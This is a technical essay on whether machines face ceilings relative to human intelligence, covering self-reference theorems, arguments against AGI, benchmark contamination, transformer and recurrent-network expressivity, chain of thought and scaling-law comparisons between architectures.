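- It is *accurate*, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know".
- It is *trusted*, meaning that some group of people assume it is accurate.
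- It is *human-level*, meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

One of their examples is judging whether a computer program always finishes. In the simplest version, they construct a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will finish. The program runs forever if the AI answers "yes" and stops immediately if the AI gives any other answer.

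An accurate AI can't answer "yes", because doing so would make the answer wrong. It must give some other answer, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but the AI can't give that answer itself, so it isn't human-level by the definition. Developers could train a new version to handle this program, but someone could then write another program that consults the new version.

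Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that an accurate, trusted AI can't judge without running for almost *T* steps, though people who trust the AI can prove in a few lines that the program won't finish within *T* steps. If *T* is a trillion, a chip that carries out a billion steps per second would need nearly 17 minutes.

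Letting the AI answer with probabilities doesn't help much. Even if its probabilities can be off by up to 25 percentage points, there is a program that finishes at least 99% of the time for which the AI must always decline to give a probability.

The proofs are correct, but the definitions are very strict. A system fails to be human-level if it misses a single problem that somebody can solve, and people would fail this test too. Suppose the program queries Alice, an expert who is never wrong, instead of an AI. Alice can't answer "yes" without becoming wrong, but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program finishes. By the same definitions, Alice isn't human-level. A second AI that trusted the first could also solve the problem that the first can't. The theorem therefore describes what any reasoner, human or machine, can say about a program built to contradict it.

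The requirement of perfect accuracy matters just as much. An AI that made one mistake in a billion answers wouldn't meet it, so the theorem wouldn't prevent that AI from surpassing people at everything they care about. Bob's proof also depends on his trust being justified, because if the AI wrongly answers "yes", the program runs forever and Bob has "proved" something false.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that consult an AI about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Such programs are a good reason not to expect an AI that can certify every program as safe, but they have little bearing on how capable an AI could be.

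### Are minds too complex to model?

Van Rooij and colleagues let their imaginary engineer have perfect examples of human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny that anyone could ever collect adequate ones. They defend the thesis of their 2022 book, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. In outline, they argue that:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
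2. People and their surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
4. Computers therefore can't reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't claim the mind is non-physical. The formal part of their case concerns *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, so players who start with £100 have about £13,000 on average after 100 rounds. But a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, is left with about 52 pence.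 A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing situations outside the range of any data collected so far, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee that a system will do well later. They are right, but this doesn't prove that the system will fail. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone doesn't make those systems impossible to model, and step 3 needs other support.

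Human brains face the same changing world, can also learn only from the past, and don't contain a perfect model of their surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith write that brains nonetheless respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But if one physical system can do this, they need to explain why another couldn't.

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) makes a related objection to Landgrebe and Smith's book, which holds that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. People's abilities vary, and an AI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith also demand that self-driving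 cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't come close to that standard, so Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents instead.

Rapaport also notes that the book's argument covers only the types of mathematical model known today. It does not prove that other types are impossible. The complex-systems specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite even describe such systems as algorithmic.

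In their new paper, Landgrebe and Smith also object to David Deutsch's principle that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system. They argue that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a strong practical objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to language models or AlphaZero, whose developers never tried to do that.

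Their last objection to Deutsch is that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one of the many courses the brain's activity could take, so it couldn't predict events in an open environment. But intelligence doesn't require such predictions. If a simulated chemist's thoughts diverged from the original chemist's after a few seconds, the simulation could still do chemistry in an unpredictable world, as the original does.

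### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI systems' rising test scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, probably because the solutions were in their training data.

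Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as evidence that the benchmark overstated what the models could do. Memorised solutions do inflate a score, but many of the flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, would have lowered it. OpenAI's staff also chose problems that the model had trouble with, so the rest of the benchmark may contain a much smaller share of flawed problems.

The paper also compares scores on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, with scores on SWE-bench Verified. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. The 23% figure was about a year old when they published, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

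Landgrebe and Smith have better grounds for distrusting individual scores. A review of 55 studies found no method that consistently detects whether a model has trained on test questions. Some companies also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test can't show that an ability is missing. They also acknowledge that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to avoid these problems.

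Their argument leads to a prediction that others can check. They expect constantly renewed tests to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues was such a test, because it used newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of them as a competition-winning planner, even when random strings replaced all the names.

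## What can each neural network architecture compute, and what can it not?

Computer scientists have proved limits on particular kinds of neural network, although the broader arguments that every machine must stay below people have not held up. These proofs concern an architecture's *expressivity*, the set of tasks it can carry out under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training finds that setting. Transformers and recurrent networks have nearly opposite weaknesses. The proofs cover networks that read their input once and answer immediately, but most AI systems now do much more than that.

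### Shallow circuits

Theorists usually study transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit passes zeros and ones through levels of simple components called gates, and all the gates on a level work at the same time. Its depth is the number of levels, which is also the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this comparison has established.

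**TC⁰** is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. A gate can have any number of inputs, and one type, the majority gate, outputs 1 only when more than half of its inputs are 1. These circuits can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰.

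**NC¹** allows slightly deeper computation. Its gates have at most two inputs each, but the number of levels can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. Most experts believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody had proved this by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that even TC⁰ and P might be the same.

A transformer that answers in one pass stays within TC⁰ because its number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text. Each layer compares every position with the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information there, and does a little further processing. The averaging is the hard part because it involves adding up many numbers at once, but majority gates can do that in a fixed number of levels. If one layer takes 20 levels of gates, a 32-layer transformer takes 640 for a text of 100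 tokens or 100,000, although the longer text needs more gates in each level.

The proof assumes a limit on how many digits each of the network's numbers can have, though this limit may grow slowly with the length of the text. This matches real hardware reasonably well. If the limit is fixed, the transformer falls into an even smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates.

### The shell game with five cups

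In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. Suppose there are five cups and the ball starts at position 1. The swaps are 1↔3, 2↔5, 3↔4, 1↔2 and 4↔5. The ball moves to position 3, stays there during the second swap, moves to 4, stays again and ends at 5. If the last swap had come first, the ball would have ended at position 4. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough to find the ball.

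This is an example of *state tracking*, which means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a series of changes. Other examples are following a chess game from a list of moves and following the variables in a computer program.

The obvious method handles one swap at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A faster method merges each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so merging two rearrangements is quick. If many workers merge pairs at the same time, 1,024 swaps become 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the shell game in NC¹.

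David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a series of swaps of five objects, such as cups. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Assuming they differ, each such transformer fails beyond some number of swaps. With four cups or fewer, a shortcut within TC⁰ gives the final order.

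The theorem doesn't specify how many swaps are too many. If a transformer could do one round of merging in two layers, 32 layers would be enough for 2¹⁶, or 65,536, swaps. A deep network could therefore do well at ordinary lengths without contradicting the proof, if training can find the right settings.

### What a recurrent network can't recall

State tracking suits a recurrent network, which can keep the current arrangement in its state and update it after each swap. Older recurrent networks had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow. Newer *linear* recurrent networks multiply the state by a matrix (a table of numbers) for each token. Like swaps, these matrices can be combined in pairs, so the networks can process a long text in parallel.

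Some of them gave up state tracking in the process. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, explain how a small change restores it in a design called Gated DeltaNet. The important part of its update multiplies the state by

I − β**kk**ᵀ,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, **k** is a direction that the network chooses for each token, and β is the strength of the update. Suppose there are two cups, and the state is (1, 0) if the ball is on the left and (0, 1) if it is on the right. With **k** = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the update turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), so the network no longer knows where the ball is. With β = 2, it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is a swap. The original design limited β to 1, and the change raises the limit to 2. The matrix can then have what mathematicians call a negative eigenvalue, meaning that it can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking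 it.

Recurrent networks have a different weakness in looking things up. Suppose a network's state holds 1,000 bits, and it reads a list of 1,001 bits before learning which bit it has to report. There are twice as many possible lists as states, so some two different lists leave the network in the same state. It will then give the same answers for both lists, so wherever they differ, it will be wrong about one of them. This argument doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes.

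A transformer avoids the problem by storing information about every earlier token. In one configuration that Merrill and colleagues examine, a standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes to store this information for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about one megabyte for a text of any length. The recurrent network has a ceiling on recall because its memory is small, and developers can raise that ceiling by making the state larger.

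### Hybrids can do what neither parent can

A hybrid has both kinds of layer, so it can track states and look things up. Merrill and colleagues prove that it can also solve *state-based recall*, a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a list of bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The task is to find the bit that one of the variables points to after the swaps.

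For example, take the list 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, with variable *a* pointing to place 7, *c* to place 4 and *e* to place 5. After *a* swaps with *c* and then with *e*, it points to place 5, so the answer is 1. Anyone who ignored the swaps would look in place 7 and answer 0.

A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to follow the swaps and then an attention layer to fetch the bit. It can also fetch all five bits first and then swap them. A transformer can't follow arbitrarily many swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a recurrent network can't store an arbitrarily long list. Programs constantly combine swapping and fetching, so Merrill and colleagues present the problem as a miniature version of running code.

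They also trained small networks to test the theory. Each had four layers and learned from short pieces of program-like text. The table gives the share of correct answers on 256 new examples at the easiest and hardest settings.

| Task | Transformer | Linear recurrent network | Hybrid | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 updates | 51% | 100% | 100% | about 20% |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23% | 100% | 100% | about 20% |
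| Recall, 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 50% |
| State-based recall, 4 swaps and 4 bits | 82% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| State-based recall, 128 swaps and 128 bits | 54% | 64% | 100% | 50% |

The recurrent network and the hybrid tracked 128 updates perfectly, although they were trained on at most 64. Without the change to β, accuracy on 128 updates fell to 22% for the recurrent network and 36% for the hybrid. The hybrid's accuracy on the hardest state-based recall task also fell, to 57%.

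These results agree with the theorems, but the transformer's failures are not all due to limited expressivity. It got only 51% with four updates, even though no theorem rules out a four-layer transformer that can handle them. Training failed to find settings that work. The figures come from the best of several training runs for each architecture, so they show what each can achieve in a good run.

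The advantage is less clear in real programming. Merrill and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter hybrid and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored 17.1 on a group of coding tests and the transformer scored 19.6. After further training, the hybrid led slightly, 32.9 to 32.1. Coding tests at this level may rarely require a model to track long chains of swaps internally. The hybrid learned more efficiently from its training data overall, but that concerns how performance grows with scale.

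### Chain of thought, padding and looping

A transformer can also solve the shell game by writing down the arrangement of the cups after every swap. It can easily work out each new arrangement in one pass, because that depends only on the previous arrangement and the next swap. The written text acts like a recurrent network's state, and the transformer can still attend to anything earlier.

The same idea lets a transformer imitate any computer program, by writing out each step a Turing machine takes to run it. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the machine's movements so far to get its current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

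How much this adds depends on the length of the chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer whose chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can still solve only problems in TC⁰. A chain about as long as the input is enough for any task a computer can do in a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the chain, it can do anything a Turing machine can. Some of these proofs use an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to all the best-matching positions and ignores the rest.

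Developers can also give a network more computation without having it write anything meaningful. *Padding* adds blank tokens to the end of the input, so the network can do more work in parallel. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the number of pairs that attention can compare from about a million to about a trillion. *Looping* runs the text through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what these changes let a network compute.

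| System | Problems it can solve | Steps in series for an input of length *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | Only problems in TC⁰ | Fixed |
| Transformer with padding | Exactly TC⁰ | Fixed |
| Hybrid with padding | All of NC¹ and possibly more | Grows with log *n* |
| Transformer with padding, looped about log *n* times | Exactly TC¹, which includes NC¹ | Grows with log *n* |
| Transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length | Exactly P | Grows as a power of *n* |
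| Transformer with an unlimited chain of thought | Everything computable | No limit |

Padding lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it, because it adds parallel computation without adding sequential steps. Looping adds sequential steps, so it can take a transformer further, to classes such as TC¹, which is like TC⁰ except that the number of levels may grow with log *n*. More loops give higher classes, which together approach the set of all problems that a computer can solve very quickly with enough parallel processors. Svete and colleagues also find that, once a padded transformer has enough numerical precision, making it wider or changing the type of attention doesn't change its class. The limit therefore seems to come from the number of sequential steps and is unlikely to result from how theorists model attention.

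The TC⁰ ceiling thus applies to a single pass, and a complete system can exceed it by taking more steps in series. This can be slow. Merging 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds, but writing out 1,000 arrangements of five cups takes at least 5,000 tokens, each requiring its own pass through the network. At 100 tokens per second, that takes at least 50 seconds. If P and NP differ, some planning problems also need a chain of thought whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

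Using an external tool often takes less computation. A model that can write and run a short program needs to describe the swaps only once, and an ordinary processor will work through them in a few millionths of a second. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave 12 language models puzzles that involved rearranging up to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% with written reasoning alone, and 76–94% when they could call a program that searches for a solution. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the puzzle to the program or copying its answer. The program itself made no errors, so other tools may help less.

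### The price of a deeper pass

Developers could add depth by building networks that do more steps in series in every pass, as older recurrent networks did. To read 8,000 tokens, a recurrent network must make 8,000 updates one after another, while a 32-layer transformer needs only 32 layers' worth of steps. Modern chips do many calculations at once, so a transformer uses much more of their capacity than a recurrent network does. Training on trillions of tokens is practical only for architectures that can process long texts in parallel.

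Merrill and colleagues call this the tradeoff between expressivity and parallelism. An architecture that could solve every problem in P in a single pass could not run efficiently in parallel on long texts, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel method, which most experts doubt. They argue that hybrids offer a better tradeoff than transformers because hybrids can compute more and are almost as easy to run in parallel.

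Chain of thought avoids part of the tradeoff. A transformer can learn to predict all the tokens of an existing worked solution in parallel, because the whole text is available from the start. It has to work step by step only when it writes its own solution. A developer can therefore train a shallow network quickly and still get a system that solves problems that take many sequential steps, as long as users are willing to wait.

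### The brain's hundred steps

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that brains have a similar shortage of serial steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* explains the calculation behind what it calls the "hundred-step-rule". People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At five milliseconds per step, only about 100 steps fit into half a second. The AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for less general versions of these tasks. *How brains are built* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from tasks that take a few hundred milliseconds, which is enough time for at most hundreds of serial steps. The brain must therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel.

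A quick glance thus resembles one pass through a transformer in that both are wide, shallow computations. The resemblance is strongest for the fastest visual tasks. *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's argument that these tasks are too fast for signals to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones, though neurons within each area can still exchange signals.

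The brain can use its loops for anything slower. The paper's full title refers to "the iterative use of not-always-correct rapid neural computation", which also fairly describes a language model's chain of thought. Someone watching a shell game behaves much like a recurrent network, following the ball with their eyes and forgetting where it was before. The same person would do badly at recalling one of 128 random bits after hearing the list once, unless they could write the list down.

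Complexity classes concern ever longer inputs, so they don't strictly apply to a brain, which has a fixed size, or to any real transformer, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. But the comparison suggests that the two might have different resource-bound ceilings on work that must be done in series. At five milliseconds per step, a brain gets through about 200 steps in series per second, while a 100-layer transformer that writes 50 tokens per second passes through 5,000 layers. The ratio means little, because a layer and a neuron's response are very different units, but chips clearly have far more room to speed up than neurons do. This gives machines an advantage on problems that can't be split into parallel parts that extra neurons couldn't make up for.

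### Can training find what the architecture allows?

The theorems don't establish what a network will learn in training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested the popular view that transformers can only *interpolate*, which means handling new cases by their similarity to training examples. It used a task where similarity gives the wrong answer.

The task was to predict how a row of black and white cells changes over time. Each cell becomes black if it and its two neighbours include an odd number of black cells, and white otherwise. Gray left one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the training feedback. Suppose the missing pattern is three black cells, which produces black. The patterns that differ from it in only one cell all have two black cells and produce white, so a learner that goes by similarity will answer "white". Gray proved that several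 standard interpolation methods must make this mistake.

The network could still find the right answer indirectly. It had to predict four time steps in a row, and a mistake on the missing pattern caused later mistakes on other patterns, where it did get feedback. A two-layer transformer learned the missing rule in eight of 80 training runs. When Gray trained for more than four times as long on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. With a more complicated rule, all ten runs succeeded when the network predicted several steps, and none did when it predicted only one.

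The transformer's design was the same throughout, so the differences came from training. This is strong evidence that the architecture doesn't limit transformers to interpolation, but we can infer little from it about how often large language models go beyond interpolation. Someone who saw only the single-step runs could have concluded that transformers can't learn the rule at all.

Guo and colleagues draw the opposite kind of conclusion from their puzzles. They define a model's "deterministic horizon" as the number of swaps at which its accuracy falls to 50%, and found values between 19 and 31 for all 12 models. They argue that attention spreads over more and more text as a chain of thought gets longer, so the model makes more mistakes per step. For GPT-4o, their formula for the chance of completing *m* steps without an error is at most

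exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001 × *m*(*m* + 1)/2).

The first term represents a constant error rate of about 2% per step, and the second adds a tenth of a percentage point to that rate with each further step. The table shows the formula's results for GPT-4o and what they would be if every kind of error were a tenth as common.

| Steps | GPT-4o | With a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 97% |
| 30 | 34% | 90% |
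| 50 | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.09% | 49% |

The horizon increases from 22 steps to about 99. It therefore measures reliability, and it is a ceiling only if training can't make the errors rarer.

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes that claim. Its abstract describes an accuracy ceiling "set by architecture alone" that training cannot move. But Guo also calls the horizon "a capacity phenomenon, not an expressivity impossibility", and the proof relies on assumptions about how errors spread, such as that every layer amplifies them by about the same factor. The conference paper by Guo and colleagues is more cautious and presents its limit on attention as consistent with the measurements, not as an unconditional law.

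The main evidence that training can't help is an experiment on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. After further training on 5,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on the harder puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or more examples might do better. Their other results also suggest that architecture isn't the only factor. o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3 with 29. Guo and colleagues attribute this to o3-mini's reasoning strategies, which a model learns in training.

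The theorems on chain of thought are also evidence against a fixed horizon. If a model may swap any two neighbours, it can solve all of these puzzles by moving items into place one at a time and writing down the result of each swap. A transformer with the right settings could do this for far more than 31 swaps. In the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a correct 1,729-step elevator plan, which shows that a language model can stay accurate for far more than 31 steps. However, running an elevator repeats the same few actions and requires keeping track of less than a swapping puzzle does.

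## Do architectures level off at different heights as they are scaled up?

The theorems on expressivity concern what a network could compute with ideal settings. To find out how well real training works, researchers train larger and larger networks on more and more text and fit a curve to the results. If one architecture's curve flattened at a worse level than another's, that would be evidence of different ceilings.

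### The scaling law

Researchers usually measure a model's success by its average prediction error, or *loss*, on text it hasn't seen before. This is the same measure as in Solomonoff induction, but with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms (bits). If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

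A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as the model's size, data or compute grows. The best-known version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is

L(*N*, *D*) = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A/*N*^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/*D*^β is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain with unlimited size and data.

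The table applies the formula to a transformer, using values that Merrill and colleagues fitted in their study of hybrids: E = 1.55, A = 66.6, B = 94.9 and both exponents 0.22.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Irreducible loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 2.76 |
| 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
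| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.55 | 0 | 0 | 1.55 |

Two architectures could differ in three ways:

- If one has a lower E, it will end up with a lower loss however large both become.
- If one has a larger exponent, the resources it saves will grow with scale. But if both have the same E, they still approach the same floor.
- If one has a smaller A or B, it saves a fixed factor in parameters or data at every scale.

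Architectures would have different final plateaus only if they differed in E. Even with the same E, an architecture with a larger exponent could have a much higher ceiling at any budget people can afford.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

Merrill and colleagues fitted the formula to a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured the loss at five amounts of data, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. This gave 35 measurements per architecture. They used the same training text and optimiser settings for all three, and averaged the loss over 11 collections of text, including books, Wikipedia and computer code.

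The researchers fitted the results in two ways. One fit left all five values in the formula free, and the other fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture. The table shows E from each fit, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Architecture | E with free exponents | E with fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) |
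| Linear recurrent network | 1.46 (1.16–1.75) | 1.61 (1.59–1.62) |

The order of the architectures reverses completely between the two fits. The recurrent network has the lowest floor in one and the highest in the other. The intervals in the last column are narrow only because the researchers chose the exponents in advance.

The seven-billion-parameter transformer and hybrid give another reason to distrust that column. With fixed exponents, the formula predicts losses within 0.01 of each other, because the transformer's lower floor cancels the hybrid's other advantages. The hybrid actually reached 2.14 and the transformer 2.17, although the hybrid's figure comes from slightly less data.

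The exponents were also statistically indistinguishable when the researchers left them free. The one clear difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer in the fit with fixed exponents. If the other terms are equal, the transformer matches the hybrid's loss when it has

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much data. A 13% difference in B has such a large effect because loss falls slowly as data grow.

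Results from the seven-billion-parameter models are roughly consistent with this estimate. The transformer needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the hybrid, which reached the same final loss on ordinary web text with 35% fewer. The fit with free exponents projects that this ratio will grow from 1.3 at one billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. But the 95% interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8, so the hybrid might not save any tokens at that size.

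### How a missing ability would affect the curve

Merrill and colleagues also propose a link between these curves and expressivity. They treat language as many separate skills, some common and some rare, which a model learns one at a time. An architecture may have no compact way to carry out some of these skills.

The model might still learn such a skill by storing a large table of common cases. This takes more parameters and data, which raises A or B, but with unlimited resources the model would perform just as well. Or it might never learn the skill fully, in which case E is higher.

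Suppose the loss is 1.5 on text that depends on fully learned skills and 2.5 on text that depends on partly learned ones. If an architecture can only partly learn the skills behind 2% of the text, its irreducible loss is 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 1.52, compared with 1.5 for an architecture that can learn them all fully. The fits can't reliably detect a difference of 0.02, so they don't rule out a permanent disadvantage of this kind.

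Merrill and colleagues think their results fit the first possibility better, since they found a clear difference only in B. However, one of their experiments casts doubt on the link to expressivity. When they removed the small change that lets the recurrent layers track swaps, the models scaled about as well, so something else may explain why hybrids need less data.

### Evidence for different exponents

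Earlier studies disagreed about how much architecture affects scaling. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models and found large differences between architectures. When they roughly tripled the compute per pass, loss fell from 1.75 to 1.61 for a standard transformer, but only from 2.23 to 2.16 for Performer, which approximates attention using less compute. Some architectures beat the transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones.

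These slopes are hard to interpret as exponents, because Tay and colleagues fitted straight lines without separating out the irreducible loss. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, regardless of size, and found some architectures hard to scale up sensibly.

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found much more similarity between architectures in machine translation. It compared two kinds of transformer with a mixed design in which an LSTM (long short-term memory network, the standard recurrent network before transformers) wrote the translation. A single data exponent fitted all three. With an exponent of about a quarter, an architecture whose coefficient is 10% worse can catch up by using 1.1⁴, or about 1.5, times as much data. But Bansal and colleagues caution that very different architectures might not share the same exponent, and their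 LSTM still relied on a transformer to read the original sentence.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs that had no such help. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and measured how quickly the remaining loss fell as training compute grew. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Halving the remaining loss would therefore take about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and 31,000 times for an LSTM.

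The transformer's advantage was already growing within the experiment. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, undoing several improvements that developers had made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

However, these models all had fewer than 30 million parameters and trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also note that there is little published research on how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Small errors in the exponents greatly change extrapolations. Gundlach's team estimates that by 2023, improvements since the LSTM had together made training 3,360 times as efficient. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate would fall to 485 or rise to about 36,000.

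These results don't show that recurrence itself is the problem. The newer recurrent networks in Merrill and colleagues' study had no clear disadvantage in their scaling exponents, and their projected efficiency relative to transformers improved with size.

### Models that grow during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to the transformer can produce an advantage that grows with scale. The paper tested two main changes. The first was to start training with a shallow network and deepen it partway through, either by copying its middle layers or by looping through the same layers more times. The second was to add a *boundary operator*, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block. Without this operator, the signal tends to grow as it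 passes through the network, so later layers have less effect.

The table shows how many times as much compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss. The columns give the size of the standard transformer's training run, in elementary operations.

| Change to the transformer | 10¹⁸ operations | 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra depth only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
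| Operator, with more loops added during training | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, with copied layers added during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth gave a constant advantage, while the operator and growth gave increasing ones. Looping through the same layers didn't improve the exponent by itself and helped only when combined with the operator or with growth.

Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. When they instead gave the model with the boundary operator the standard transformer's settings, its growing advantage disappeared. Tuning one architecture better than another can therefore create or hide a difference in exponents.

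The researchers also trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest amount of compute in their original fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. It used about a twentieth of GPT-3 13B's compute to match an estimate of that model's score on a set of language tests. But Chen and colleagues estimate that the new architecture reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.8 at this scale, so most of the difference from GPT-3 must have come from elsewhere, such as better training data.

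### A steeper slope or a lower floor?

Chen and colleagues assumed that every architecture has the same irreducible loss, E. They estimated E from the standard transformer and subtracted it from all the results. If growing models have a lower irreducible loss, this method could make their exponent look larger than it is.

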